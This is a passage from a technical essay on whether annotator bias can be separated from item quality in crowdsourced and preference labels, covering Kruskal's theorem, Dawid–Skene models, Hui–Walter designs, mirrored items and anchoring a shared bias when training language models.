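The standard result for full confusion matrices comes from Joseph Kruskal's 1977 theorem about three-way tables of numbers. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) applied the theorem to models with hidden classes. The joint probabilities of three annotators' labels form a three-way table, which is the sum of one simple table for each hidden class. Kruskal's theorem gives a condition under which only one set of simple tables adds up to the full table.

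Each annotator has one list of label probabilities for each class. The annotator's Kruskal rank is the largest number k such that every set of k lists is linearly independent. With C classes, the solution is unique apart from the order of the classes if the three annotators' ranks add up to at least 2C + 2. When there are two classes, an annotator has rank 2 if they accept sound and unsound memos at different rates. The ranks of three such annotators add up to 6, which equals 2C + 2.

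More classes require more annotators. The developer can put the annotators into three groups and treat each group's combined answers as one label with many possible values. With four classes, five annotators are enough for almost all error rates, whereas four would leave 19 unknowns and only 15 independent numbers to determine them. This result may not cover the memo example, because everyone on the same side has identical error rates, but a pool of four supporters and three opponents satisfies Kruskal's condition. The developer could therefore identify the four kinds of memo from such a pool, but not which name belongs to each kind.

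Kruskal's theorem requires the developer to know how often each combination of three labels occurs, and few memos may have labels from the same three people. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, use only pairs of annotators, whose joint frequencies are easier to estimate. But pairs contain less information. Compare these two descriptions of the same crowd:

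| | Share of sound memos | Each annotator accepts sound memos | Each annotator accepts unsound memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Description 2 | 60% | 74.5% | 13.3% |

Under both descriptions, each annotator accepts half of the memos and any two annotators both accept 34 per cent. With two possible labels, adding more annotators doesn't help the developer tell the descriptions apart if the developer looks only at pairs. Three annotators all accept a memo 26.0 per cent of the time under the first description and 24.9 per cent under the second. To detect this difference, the developer would need several hundred memos that all three had labelled.

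Pairs are enough when some annotators are specialists, who never give a particular label to memos that don't deserve it. In the two-class case, the developer needs one annotator who never accepts an unsound memo and one who never rejects a sound one. Raising the estimated share of sound memos above its true value would require a negative acceptance rate for one specialist, and lowering it would require a rate above 100 per cent for the other. Ibrahim and colleagues show that the method still works approximately when the specialists are nearly perfect. Their version for crowds without such reliable annotators needed two separate groups of annotators, each with specialists for every class. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) reduced this to one group.

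### A separate problem for each direction

If the developer knows which side each memo supports, the stance-dependent model splits into two ordinary Dawid–Skene problems, one for supporting memos and one for opposing memos. Each problem has its own share of sound memos and its own pair of acceptance rates for each annotator. Three informative annotators are enough to solve both, whatever their stances.

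This works even if every annotator in the memo example supports the policy, leaving no opponents to balance the ratings. The supporting memos still form two clusters, with acceptance rates of 95 and 60 per cent, and the opposing memos form two clusters at 40 and 5 per cent. The annotators' bias raises both supporting clusters and lowers both opposing ones, so it doesn't change which memos belong to the upper cluster on each side. With enough labels per memo, the model can separate the clusters and classify the upper one on each side as "sound".

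Naming the clusters is harder than in the ordinary model because the developer can swap the names on each side independently, and all four possible namings fit the data equally well. Choosing the right one requires annotators to be better than chance within each direction, not just overall. Suppose they accept 90 per cent of sound supporting memos and 30 per cent of unsound ones, but 40 per cent of sound opposing memos and 60 per cent of unsound ones, perhaps because supporters find a strong case against their side threatening. If the four kinds of memo are equally common, these annotators accept 65 per cent of sound memos and 45 per cent of unsound ones, which is better than chance overall. But if the developer named the cluster with the higher acceptance rate "sound" on both sides, every opposing memo would be mislabelled.

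The log-odds formula given earlier for the stance-dependent confusion matrix allows only two of the four namings. It uses the same τ on both sides, so soundness must either raise acceptance on both or lower it on both. That assumption is false in this example, so the formula would fit badly, and the developer could at least notice the problem from the poor fit.

Statisticians have studied this formula in a more general form, as a latent class model with covariates. In 2004, Huang and Bandeen-Roche proposed four conditions for its parameters to be identifiable. In terms of memos, they are:

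- There are at least as many independent label probabilities as unknowns.
- All effects are finite. An annotator who accepted every supporting memo, sound or not, could violate this.
- The covariates vary and none duplicates another. If every memo supported the policy, the developer could not separate an annotator's stance bias from leniency.
- No class has label probabilities that are a weighted sum of those of the other classes.

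Ouyang and Xu's *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* shows that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The conditions can be insufficient when only one annotator responds to one of the hidden attributes. If memos differed in soundness and polish, and all but one annotator judged only polish, the data could satisfy all four conditions without determining which memos were sound. Ouyang and Xu replace the last condition with Kruskal's rank condition, which guarantees a unique solution. In their model, a covariate's effect can differ between annotators but must be the same for every class, as with the coefficient b in the stance-dependent model.

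### Dependence on independent errors

All these results depend on annotators making independent errors, and a shared liking for polished prose violates that assumption. Suppose half of the memos are sound and half are polished, the two qualities are unrelated, and every annotator accepts 90 per cent of memos with both qualities, 50 per cent of those with one, and 10 per cent of those with neither. Each annotator is then right about soundness 70 per cent of the time, and any two annotators agree on 66 per cent of memos. From that agreement rate, the formula for reliability gives 0.57, which corresponds to an accuracy of 78 per cent. This estimate is too high because the annotators' shared response to polish increases their agreement without making them more accurate about soundness.

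Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate several tests for a disease without a perfect test for comparison. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* explains that positive correlations among tests would make this kind of model overestimate their accuracy, and that researchers can check for correlated errors only with more than three tests. With three, the model uses all seven numbers to estimate its seven unknowns, so none are left to check its fit.

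Albert and Dodd showed in 2004 that adding correlated errors to the model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. They compared different ways of modelling the correlation. One assumes that items vary continuously in how easily the tests detect them, and another assumes that some items are so clear that every test gets them right. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of studies of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, the estimated accuracy of the tests differed substantially between models. But with ten or fewer tests it was usually very hard to tell from the data which model was correct, and developers rarely collect as many as ten labels per memo.

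*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to decide in advance which ones have related errors. To do this for annotators, the developer would already need to know which flaws and attractions they share, which is much of what the developer wanted to learn from the labels.

### From two classes to continuous quality

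The stance-dependent model can also separate bias from quality only because it assumes that there are exactly two levels of quality, and that they are the same for supporting and opposing memos. Real memos vary by degrees. A continuous version of the model replaces the true label with a quality score for each memo:

log-odds that i calls j sound = q_j + u_i × direction_j,

where direction is +1 or −1 as before and u_i is annotator i's bias towards supporting memos. In the memo example, u is 1.67 for supporters and −1.67 for opponents.

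If the developer adds a number c to the quality q_j of every supporting memo, subtracts c from that of every opposing memo, and subtracts c from every u_i, the labels don't change. The table shows three sets of quality scores that give exactly the same eight acceptance rates as the memo example.

| Memo | Equal and opposite biases | Only opponents biased | Only supporters biased |
|---|---|---|---|
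| Sound, supports the policy | 1.27 | 2.94 | −0.41 |
| Sound, opposes the policy | 1.27 | −0.41 | 2.94 |
| Unsound, supports the policy | −1.27 | 0.41 | −2.94 |
| Unsound, opposes the policy | −1.27 | −2.94 | 0.41 |

If supporters are unbiased, the memos called "unsound, supports the policy" are better than those called "sound, opposes the policy". If opponents are unbiased, the memos called "unsound, opposes the policy" are better than those called "sound, supports the policy". The two-class model gives equal and opposite biases because only that solution has two levels of quality instead of four. If quality is continuous, the developer no longer has this reason to prefer that solution.

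Fitting a two-class model to continuous quality would hide this problem without solving it. If supporting memos were better than opposing ones on average, the labels would be the same as if average quality were equal and all annotators had a correspondingly stronger bias towards supporting memos. The model would therefore put the same memos in each class in both cases, and its comparison of the two sides would be wrong in at least one of them.

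### The undetermined shared bias in comparisons

Ferrara and colleagues prove the corresponding result for pairwise comparisons in Theorem 3 of *BA-DPO*. In their model, the log-odds of choosing a supporting memo over an opposing one equal the difference in quality plus the annotator's bias θ_i. If a set of quality scores and biases fits the comparisons as well as possible, then adding any constant c to the quality of each supporting memo and subtracting c from each annotator's bias gives an equally good fit. The two changes cancel in a comparison between opposite sides. In a comparison between two supporting memos, both scores rise by c, so their difference stays the same, and the bias has no effect.

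By the same theorem, these are the only equally good solutions if the pool of annotators is connected, apart from adding the same amount to both answers in a pair. A pool is connected if any two annotators are linked by a chain in which neighbours have judged at least one of the same comparisons between opposite sides. Corollary 4 divides each annotator's bias into a shared average and a personal deviation. The comparisons determine the deviations, and therefore all differences in bias between annotators, but not the average.

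In the earlier example, 67 per cent of supporters and 15 per cent of opponents chose the supporting memo. Each of the following combinations predicts these figures exactly.

| Supporters' bias | Opponents' bias | Quality of the supporting memo minus quality of the opposing memo |
|---|---|---|
| +2.4 | 0 | −1.7 |
| +1.2 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| +0.2 | −2.2 | +0.5 |
| 0 | −2.4 | +0.7 |

The difference between the two groups' biases is 2.4 in every row, but which memo is better depends on the row. With more annotators and comparisons, the developer could measure the 2.4 more precisely but still couldn't tell which row is correct. The choice of row matters because it affects what a language model writes after training. Suppose, as before, that the model initially writes both kinds of memo equally often and that training multiplies the odds of a supporting memo by exp(5 × estimated difference). It would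 then write 8 per cent supporting memos if the estimated difference is −0.5 and 92 per cent if it is +0.5.

Annotators' biases cancel when both memos are on the same side, so with enough comparisons the developer can rank the supporting memos and, separately, the opposing memos. The labels don't determine how far one ranking lies above or below the other. Ferrara and colleagues emphasise that a different formula would not solve this, because the labels would be the same whether memos on one side really were better or every annotator were equally biased in their favour.

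One exception is an annotator who always chooses the same side. Raising the estimate of their bias toward that side always makes their choices more probable, so the best-fitting value is infinite. Partial pooling keeps the estimate finite, but it then depends mostly on the group's distribution.

### The zero point in Community Notes

The Community Notes model has the same ambiguity. The earlier example added 0.5 to every annotator factor f_i and adjusted the note terms h_j to match. The same works for any number c, because

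(h_j − c × g_j) + (f_i + c) × g_j = h_j + f_i × g_j,

where g_j is the note factor. The predicted ratings stay the same, but the note terms change by different amounts for notes on opposite sides, and this can alter which ones reach the threshold.

Only the penalties on large values determine c, and their effect depends on facts unrelated to quality, such as the ratio of annotators to memos. The memo example shows this when 90 per cent of the pool are supporters, the four kinds of memo are equally common, and there are so many ratings that the penalties affect only the choice among equally good fits. With the penalties published for Birdwatch and as many memos as annotators, sound opposing memos get a term of about 0.06 and unsound supporting memos about −0.06, so the sound memos correctly rank higher. With 100 times as many annotators as memos, the terms are about −0.03 and 0.03, so the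 unsound memos rank higher. The penalty on annotator factors is a sum over annotators, so a larger pool pulls the zero point closer to the average annotator, who is a supporter here.

Andreou and Sirivianos analysed data with more than two notes per annotator, so this distortion would be smaller there. But the ratings still show how far apart annotators are but not where a neutral annotator would be. Zero could be the midpoint between the two camps, the average annotator or a member of either camp, and a developer needs outside information or an explicit assumption to choose.

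### Anonymous labels and forced choices

Many datasets contain even less information because they don't record who made each comparison, or because each person made only one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices between two answers identify only the average preference. If half of the annotators choose the supporting memo, every annotator may be undecided and choosing at random, or half may always prefer that memo and half always prefer the other. Everyone may also think the memos are equally good but have no button for a tie.

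Asking the same annotators again separates stable disagreement from random choice. Saravanan and colleagues show that

disagreement between different annotators − disagreement between one annotator's repeated answers = τ/2,

where τ now stands for persistent disagreement. To calculate it, count a choice of one memo as +1 and of the other as −1, find each annotator's average answer over many hypothetical repeats, and take the variance of these averages across annotators. Suppose supporters choose the supporting memo 80 per cent of the time and opponents choose it 20 per cent of the time, in an evenly divided pool. Two annotators drawn at random disagree 50 per cent of the time, but one annotator's two answers differ only 32 per cent of the time. The difference of 18 percentage points gives τ = 0.36. If everyone chose at random, both rates would be 50 per cent and τ would be zero.

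This calculation assumes that only an annotator's lasting preference links their first and second answers. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will appear to have a stronger preference than they do. Repeats also don't reveal hidden ties; to detect those, annotators must be able to abstain or call the two responses equal. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the developer needs both repeats and an abstention option to measure all three quantities, but they tested this only on synthetic data generated from their own model. Even with both kinds of data, persistent disagreement could reflect either prejudice or legitimate differences in values, and a bias that everyone shares produces no disagreement.

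Anonymity also prevents the developer from calculating the average strength of preference, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains. If 41 per cent of annotators choose the supporting memo, every annotator may weakly prefer the other memo, with log-odds of −0.36 of choosing the supporting one. But 35 per cent of annotators could instead have log-odds of +5 and the rest −2.24, for an average of about +0.29. The same percentage is therefore consistent with an average preference for either memo.

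### Hidden types and choices among three answers

A developer who has not recorded stances cannot, in general, identify supporters and opponents from their choices if each person makes one comparison between two answers, even with infinitely many people. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves this with a counterexample in which half of the population weights the features of an answer by β and the other half by −β. Whatever one half prefers, the other half rejects with the same probability, so each answer in every pair gets exactly 50 per cent of the vote, as it would if nobody had any preferences.

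Offering three answers changes this. Suppose a supporting memo, a balanced memo and an opposing memo have scores of 2, 0 and −2 for supporters, and −2, 0 and 2 for opponents. The table shows what an evenly divided population would choose if each person's choice probabilities were proportional to the exponentials of their scores for the memos.

| | Supporting memo | Balanced memo | Opposing memo |
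|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Opponents | 2% | 12% | 87% |
| Both groups together | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| A population with no preferences | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In the divided population, few people choose the balanced memo, though it would tie with either of the others in a two-way vote. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem by Fox and colleagues to show that the whole distribution of preferences can be identified when each person chooses once among three answers. The theorem assumes that preferences depend linearly on known features of the answers, that those features vary widely, and that the answers people see are unrelated to their preferences. A platform where people write their own requests could easily violate the last condition.

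They also tested the idea on simulated people who each made one choice. Two of the groups had exactly opposite preferences. The method trained a separate language model for each group it found. Having people choose among three answers instead of two raised the best model's accuracy from 51.5 to 58.4 per cent for one of the opposed groups and from 55.0 to 58.4 per cent for the other. For a third, unopposed group, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1 to 63.4 per cent. Models trained with the true group labels and more data were right 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the groups were not easy to recover even though they were identifiable in theory.

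*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for a model in which people's scores for different answers follow a joint normal distribution. Comparisons of two answers cannot determine the correlations between scores, such as whether people who like one supporting memo tend to like others, but choices of the best of three answers can. These correlations would reveal a stance that nobody had recorded.

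Developers can also ask each person for many comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this identifies an individual's preferences if the comparisons are varied enough, but the number required grows with the number of features in the model. Neither approach determines the shared bias. If everyone added the same amount to every supporting memo's score, their choices among any number of answers would be the same as if those memos were better by that amount.

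### Annotators with no items in common

Comparing two annotators directly requires them to have labelled the same memos. In the Dawid–Skene model, a developer can sometimes fill this gap through other people. Ibrahim and Fu show how to estimate what the joint labels of two such annotators would have been, if two further annotators have labelled items in common with them and with each other. In the simpler model with one reliability per annotator, suppose Ana and Ben have no memos in common, but Ana has shared some with Cal, Ben has shared some with Dee, and Cal and Dee have shared some with each other. Then

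r(Ana) × r(Ben) = [r(Ana) × r(Cal)] × [r(Ben) × r(Dee)] / [r(Cal) × r(Dee)].

The developer can estimate every product on the right from how often those people agree. The estimate is poor if Cal or Dee is close to guessing, because the calculation then divides by a number near zero.

For comparisons with a bias term, the requirement that the pool be connected serves the same purpose. If supporters judged one set of comparisons, opponents judged another, and nothing linked the two sets, the shared shift c could differ between the groups, and the comparisons would not determine even the difference between the groups' biases. In MultiPref, where four of 227 annotators judged each comparison, the annotators overlapped enough to avoid this.

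On platforms where people judge answers to their own requests, people with different stances may never judge the same pair of answers. If supporters of a congestion charge usually choose the supporting memo, they may be biased, or they may have asked about cities where the case for a charge was stronger. To measure how their bias differs from that of opponents, a developer has to show both groups some of the same pairs of memos, or assume that the quality of the memos doesn't depend on who asked for them.

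## Outside information that fixes the shared bias

In the comparison example, supporters of the policy chose the supporting memo 67 per cent of the time and opponents chose it 15 per cent of the time. Let B be the midpoint of the two groups' biases. A positive B means annotators as a whole lean towards supporting memos. The supporting memo is better than the opposing one by −0.5 − B log-odds. The developer can calculate the −0.5 from the labels but needs an anchor, which is information from outside the labels, to determine B.

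### Gold labels on checkable items

Developers can check parts of some memos even when they can't check the advice. A memo may forecast that traffic in the charging zone will fall by a tenth within a year, and developers can compare that forecast with traffic counts a year later. They can also check any factual claims in the memo, such as how much money another city's charge raised.

For an item with a gold label, the likelihood includes only the term for that label, not a term for every possible label. EM keeps the item's probability of being sound at 1 or 0 in every round, so the M-step uses the annotators' labels for it as direct evidence about their error rates.

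A few gold labels on each side are enough to show which cluster of memos to call "sound", but measuring B takes more. Suppose the developer finds 40 pairs of true claims, with one claim from each side, and asks five supporters and five opponents which claim in each pair is better founded. If the two sides' true claims are equally good on average, any average preference for one side is bias. The 95 per cent margin on B would be about ±0.25 log-odds, or about ±0.4 if the claims in a pair typically differ in quality by 1 log-odds.

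*Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz, 2015) used gold labels to correct a bias shared by a whole crowd. In the Galaxy Zoo 2 project, volunteers classified telescope images as smooth galaxies, disk galaxies or artifacts. For 23 per cent of the images, the majority of 20 volunteers disagreed with the reference answer. The errors depended on the image. For example, the majority answered "smooth" too rarely over much of the range of galaxy sizes.

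Their model gives each image its own confusion matrix, which applies to every volunteer. If the true class is k, the probabilities of the three answers are

softmax(xΩ_k + ε_k),

where x is a list of 52 automatically measured features of the image, Ω_k and ε_k are coefficients that the model estimates, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A hybrid version mixes this matrix with a personal one, which gets more weight for volunteers who have labelled many images. For memos, x could include item direction, and its coefficient would then capture a shared bias.

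In one run with 1,000 images, Kamar and colleagues gave the hybrid model reference answers for half the images. On the rest, majority voting was right 76 per cent of the time and the hybrid model 94 per cent. The hybrid model corrected three quarters of the majority's errors and introduced only one new error. Collecting more than three labels per image made the Dawid–Skene model less accurate, because it could not represent the shared bias. In a smaller test with at most 50 expert labels, accuracy rose faster when experts labelled the images with the least certain model predictions than when they labelled random ones.

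The conditions were easier than they would be for memos. Kamar and colleagues drew the gold and test images at random from the same collection, so the bias was the same in both. The reference answers also seem to depend on a correction that experts worked out by hand for the volunteers' known biases, so the model may partly have reproduced that correction.

### Carrying error rates over to advice

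Stance probably affects annotators' labels more for recommendations than for factual claims, because annotators can look up a claim but have to rely on judgement for a recommendation. Gemalmaz and Yin's annotators, for instance, showed a clearer political bias on the statements they most often got wrong.

The usual correction for known error rates ignores this. *AuAu* (2026) applies it to an AI judge that looks for authoritarian views in language models' answers. In terms of memos, the formula is

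estimated share of sound memos = (share accepted − f₀)/(s₀ − f₀),

where s₀ and f₀ are the rates at which the annotator accepts sound and unsound gold items. *AuAu* also repeatedly resamples the gold items, so that the reported uncertainty includes chance errors in the two rates. Resampling doesn't reveal whether the rates are right for a different kind of item.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error that results when they aren't. They study AI judges that decide whether an AI agent completed a task by reading its trajectory, the record of its actions and outputs. If the judge's true rates on the new items are s and f, and the true share of successes is π, the estimate is wrong by

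[π(s − s₀) + (1 − π)(f − f₀)]/(s₀ − f₀).

This error can be large for memos. Suppose supporters accept 90 per cent of true factual claims and 10 per cent of false ones, whichever side the claims favour, but judge whole memos as in the memo example. Suppose also that half of the memos on each side are sound. Supporters accept 77.5 per cent of supporting memos, from which the formula estimates that 84 per cent are sound. They accept 22.5 per cent of opposing memos, from which it estimates that 16 per cent are sound. The correction increases the apparent difference between the sides from 55 percentage points to 69, when the true difference is zero.

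Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of three AI judges on web tasks. The judges recognised 84 to 88 per cent of successes in the shortest third of trajectories but only 18 to 48 per cent in the longest third. In Ameur and colleagues' own partly simulated comparison of four agents, a correction with one pair of rates never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts.

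They also show how much can still be known when some kinds of item have no gold labels. If these make up 20 per cent of the items, the overall share of successes can lie anywhere in an interval 20 points wide, unless the developer assumes something about the unlabelled items. If no memo's central recommendation has a gold label, the interval runs from 0 to 100 per cent. Gold labels on sub-claims therefore fix B for advice only if annotators are as biased about recommendations as about facts.

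Gold examples can also bias an AI annotator if the developer puts them in its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that examples labelled mostly "yes" raised an AI judge's acceptance rate by about 27 percentage points on one dataset and about 16 on another, compared with less skewed examples. Mostly "no" examples did not lower the rate by a similar amount, although there was only one such set per dataset.

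### Mirrored items

A developer can avoid the need for items of known quality by writing two versions of the same item that differ only in their conclusion. For example, two reports might use the same data sources and method, but one says that traffic fell by 12 per cent after a city introduced a charge, and the other says that it rose by 12 per cent. The developer randomly assigns each annotator one version. If the versions are equally good, the gap between a group's log-odds of accepting them is that group's bias, and B is the average of the supporters' and opponents' gaps.

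Lord, Ross and Lepper used this design in 1979 with invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Supporters and opponents of the penalty both rated a study's method as better when its results supported their view. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American experiments of this general kind, with over 18,000 participants. It included experiments that attributed the same policy to different parties, but excluded those that used persuasive essays with substantially different content, because such essays aren't closely matched.

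The average effect was a correlation of 0.245, with 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. This gives some support for treating the two sides' biases as equal and opposite, at least on average across American political topics. But Ditto and colleagues point out that either side could be more biased on a particular question, depending on its commitments. For example, drivers may care more about a congestion charge than the people who would benefit from it.

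Mirrored items need many annotators, because each person should see only one version. If 100 supporters and 100 opponents judged each version of a sound memo, with the acceptance rates in the memo example, the margin of error on B would be about ±0.7 log-odds. Halving that margin would take 1,600 annotators instead of 400.

Reversing a conclusion can also change how plausible it is, not only whether it suits the reader. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this confounds the usual experiments, because a reader may doubt the reversed study for the Bayesian reasons described earlier rather than because they dislike the result. A developer who wants to remove both influences doesn't need to tell them apart. A greater difficulty is that the reversed version may be less plausible to everyone. If nobody can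 see how charging drivers would increase traffic, both groups will rate the reversed version lower, and the developer will mistake this for a shared bias towards memos that support the charge.

A full policy argument is harder to reverse than a number in a study, and asking an AI system to argue both sides doesn't guarantee that the two arguments will be equally good. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an AI judge rated arguments against the writing model's prior belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported than arguments for it. The judge could itself be biased, so the developer can't simply use its ratings to make the two versions equal.

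Hiding the direction is sometimes an alternative. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests whether language models answer the same question about an international conflict differently when the two countries are swapped. To check the AI judge that compares the answers, the researchers masked the countries' names, which changed the scores only slightly. A developer could replace "congestion charge" with "the measure" in a statistical argument. This wouldn't work in a memo about traffic, because annotators would guess what the measure was.

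### Stance on a scale with a meaningful zero

A developer can also ask annotators, before they read anything, for the probability p that the charge would benefit the city. The log-odds ln[p/(1 − p)] are zero at 50 per cent, positive for people who expect a benefit and negative for people who don't. On a seven-point agreement scale, a 4 may mean uncertainty, indifference or "it depends". *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants rated the probability that an AI system's answer was right, both before and after they discussed it with the system.

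The developer can estimate B even from a pool without opponents by assuming that someone at 50 per cent has no bias and that bias grows in proportion to the log-odds of the probability an annotator gives. Suppose annotators who gave a probability of 80 per cent choose the supporting memo 67 per cent of the time, and those who gave 60 per cent choose it 46 per cent of the time. If stance and choice rate are both converted to log-odds, a straight line through these two points reaches −0.5 at a stance of zero, which corresponds to 50 per cent. An unbiased annotator would therefore prefer the opposing memo by 0.5 log-odds.

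This extrapolation is sensitive to errors in what people report. If random error accounts for 30 per cent of the variance in reported stances, the fitted line is 30 per cent too flat. For a pool whose average stance is 80 per cent, the estimate at zero would be about −0.14 instead of −0.5. If the pool's average stance is zero, the estimate is unaffected, because the flattened line still passes through the pool's average. Asking each person twice, some weeks apart, shows roughly how unreliable the answers are. AI annotators need several differently worded questions, because their stated positions depend heavily on the prompt. *MillStone* (2025) reviews work by Röttger and colleagues that found this.

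Someone who thinks the charge is as likely to help as not may still be biased about the policy because they oppose it on principle. Detecting that bias would require a second question about values.

Asking the question can also change the ratings. An annotator who has just written "80 per cent" may feel bound to defend it or try harder to appear fair. The developer can test for this by asking a random half of the annotators immediately before the task and the other half several weeks earlier. If supporters and opponents differ more in one half, the timing of the question has affected the ratings.

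### Two populations with different base rates

In medicine, Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way to estimate the error rates of two tests without knowing who was ill. They applied both tests to two populations in which the disease was not equally common. In each population there are four possible combinations of results, and their frequencies give three independent numbers, so there are six in total. The model has six unknowns: the share of ill people in each population, and a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each test. The probability that both tests are positive, as *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* writes it, is

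p × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂),

where p is the share of ill people in that population, Se is the share of ill people a test detects and Sp is the share of healthy people it clears.

Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 per cent of the first group and 71.7 per cent of the second were infected, and that the two tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 per cent of cases. An earlier study of patients with confirmed tuberculosis had found miss rates of 3.0 and 3.3 per cent. As in the Dawid–Skene model, swapping "ill" and "healthy" gives a second solution, which they ruled out by assuming that the standard test was better than chance.

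With memos, two annotators could serve as the two tests, and batches of supporting and opposing memos as the two populations. But the method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. With stance-dependent error the rates differ, so there are ten unknowns and still only six numbers. The next table shows the result for two supporters who judge as in the memo example.

| | True value | Hui–Walter estimate |
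|---|---|---|
| Share of supporting memos that are sound | 50% | 92% |
| Share of opposing memos that are sound | 50% | 8% |
| Acceptance of sound memos | 95% or 40%, depending on the side | 83% |
| Acceptance of unsound memos | 60% or 5%, depending on the side | 17% |

The estimates reproduce all six numbers exactly, so the developer could not detect the problem from the fit. The method assumes equal error rates on both sides, and therefore no shared bias, so all of the actual shared bias appears in the estimates as a difference in quality.

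A developer could instead split the supporting memos into batches from an older and a newer AI system, and do the same for the opposing memos. Stance then has a constant effect within each comparison. This requires two annotators instead of three but, as in the three-annotator model, it can't show whether "sound" means the same level of quality on both sides.

The method also needs a lot of data. For a planned trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* found that 50,000 samples would estimate a detection rate of 70 per cent only to within about 5 points. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) adds that dependence between the tests makes the model unidentifiable, and that adding more tests or populations can't fix this. Results on AI classifiers have been mixed. In *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024), the estimates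 were close in one dataset, but in another the true base rates fell outside the estimated intervals for both populations.

### Declaring someone neutral

The easiest way to anchor the bias is to declare that some group of annotators has no bias on average. For several such conventions, the table shows how often a language model in the comparison example would write supporting memos after training with β = 5, if it wrote both kinds of memo equally often before training.

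| What the developer declares | Supporting memo's advantage | Supporting memos after training |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents are neutral | −1.7 | 0.02% |
| The midpoint between the groups is neutral | −0.5 | 8% |
| The two memos are equally good | 0 | 50% |
| The mean of a pool with 80 per cent supporters is neutral | +0.2 | 75% |
| Supporters are neutral | +0.7 | 97% |

All five fit the comparisons equally well, so choosing one is not a finding about the memos. The developer may have good reasons for the choice, such as fairness between the two sides, but should state it before seeing which memo it favours.

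*PoliticsBench* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with AI judges. It averaged the scores of three judges chosen to span the political range of the models it had tested, with positive scores meaning left-leaning. A clearly left-leaning answer averaged +50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one +15.5. The neutral point could therefore be zero, the balanced answer's score or the midpoint of the two partisan scores (−6.1). The judges agreed closely with one another, but their agreement doesn't show which of these points is neutral.

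Treating experts as neutral is the same kind of choice. Walter and Irwig warn medical researchers against assuming that a senior clinician is always right, because this distorts everyone else's estimated error rates. If transport economists favour congestion charges more than the evidence warrants, treating them as neutral will make an unbiased annotator appear biased against the charges.

### A trusted reference score

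A more detailed version of this approach uses the reference group's score for each item instead of assuming only that the group is neutral on average. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used it to measure self-bias, the tendency of AI judges to overrate their own answers. They collected 5,364 answers from nine language models and had three trained people rate each one. They then fitted a regression in which the rating that judge j gives an answer is

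baseline + δ_j + β_j × (mean human rating) + γ_j × (1 if j wrote the answer) + λ × (1 if a related model wrote it),

plus a constant for the aspect of quality being rated and random error. The δ term captures the judge's leniency and β how closely the judge follows the human ratings. The self-bias γ is the extra score that a judge gives its own answers when people rated them no higher.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. These biases were often small, but so were the differences between models. Two leading models differed by 0.02, which was about the size of the self-bias. The main results were similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for answer length, or replaced the human ratings with ratings from AI judges in other model families.

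For memos, the developer can replace "j wrote the answer" with "the memo agrees with j's stance". Any bias in the reference panel then affects every estimate. If the panel overrates supporting memos by 0.3 points and β is 1, the estimate of each annotator's bias towards supporting memos will be 0.3 too low.

Random error in the panel's ratings can also cause the regression to attribute a real difference in quality to bias. If supporting memos really are one point better, but 30 per cent of the variance in the panel's ratings within each side is noise, the regression attributes 0.3 of that point to bias. This noise can be large. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study, all three raters agreed 81 per cent of the time, but a measure that corrects for chance agreement averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect.

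The panel doesn't have to read every memo. Ameur and colleagues recommend that people label a random sample and that the developer combine their labels with predictions for all the items. The estimate is the average over all items of

prediction + (R/φ) × (panel's label − prediction),

where φ is the item's known chance of being sampled, and R is 1 if it was sampled and 0 otherwise. With φ = 0.12, each sampled item's prediction error counts about eight times, to represent the items nobody checked. On average the result equals what the panel would have said about all the items, even if the predictions are poor. In the simulations, checking 12 per cent of the items gave an average error of about 0.02, compared with 0.08 for error rates carried over from 4,800 labels collected elsewhere. For memos, the developer would calculate the estimate separately for each side. It would reproduce the panel's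 view of the two sides at much lower cost, including any bias in that view.

### Reporting a range of shared bias

When no anchor is beyond dispute, the developer can report how the verdict changes with B.

| Assumed shared bias B | Supporters' and opponents' biases | Supporting memo's advantage | Supporting memos after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | +0.2 and −2.2 | +0.5 | 92% |
| −0.5 | +0.7 and −1.7 | 0 | 50% |
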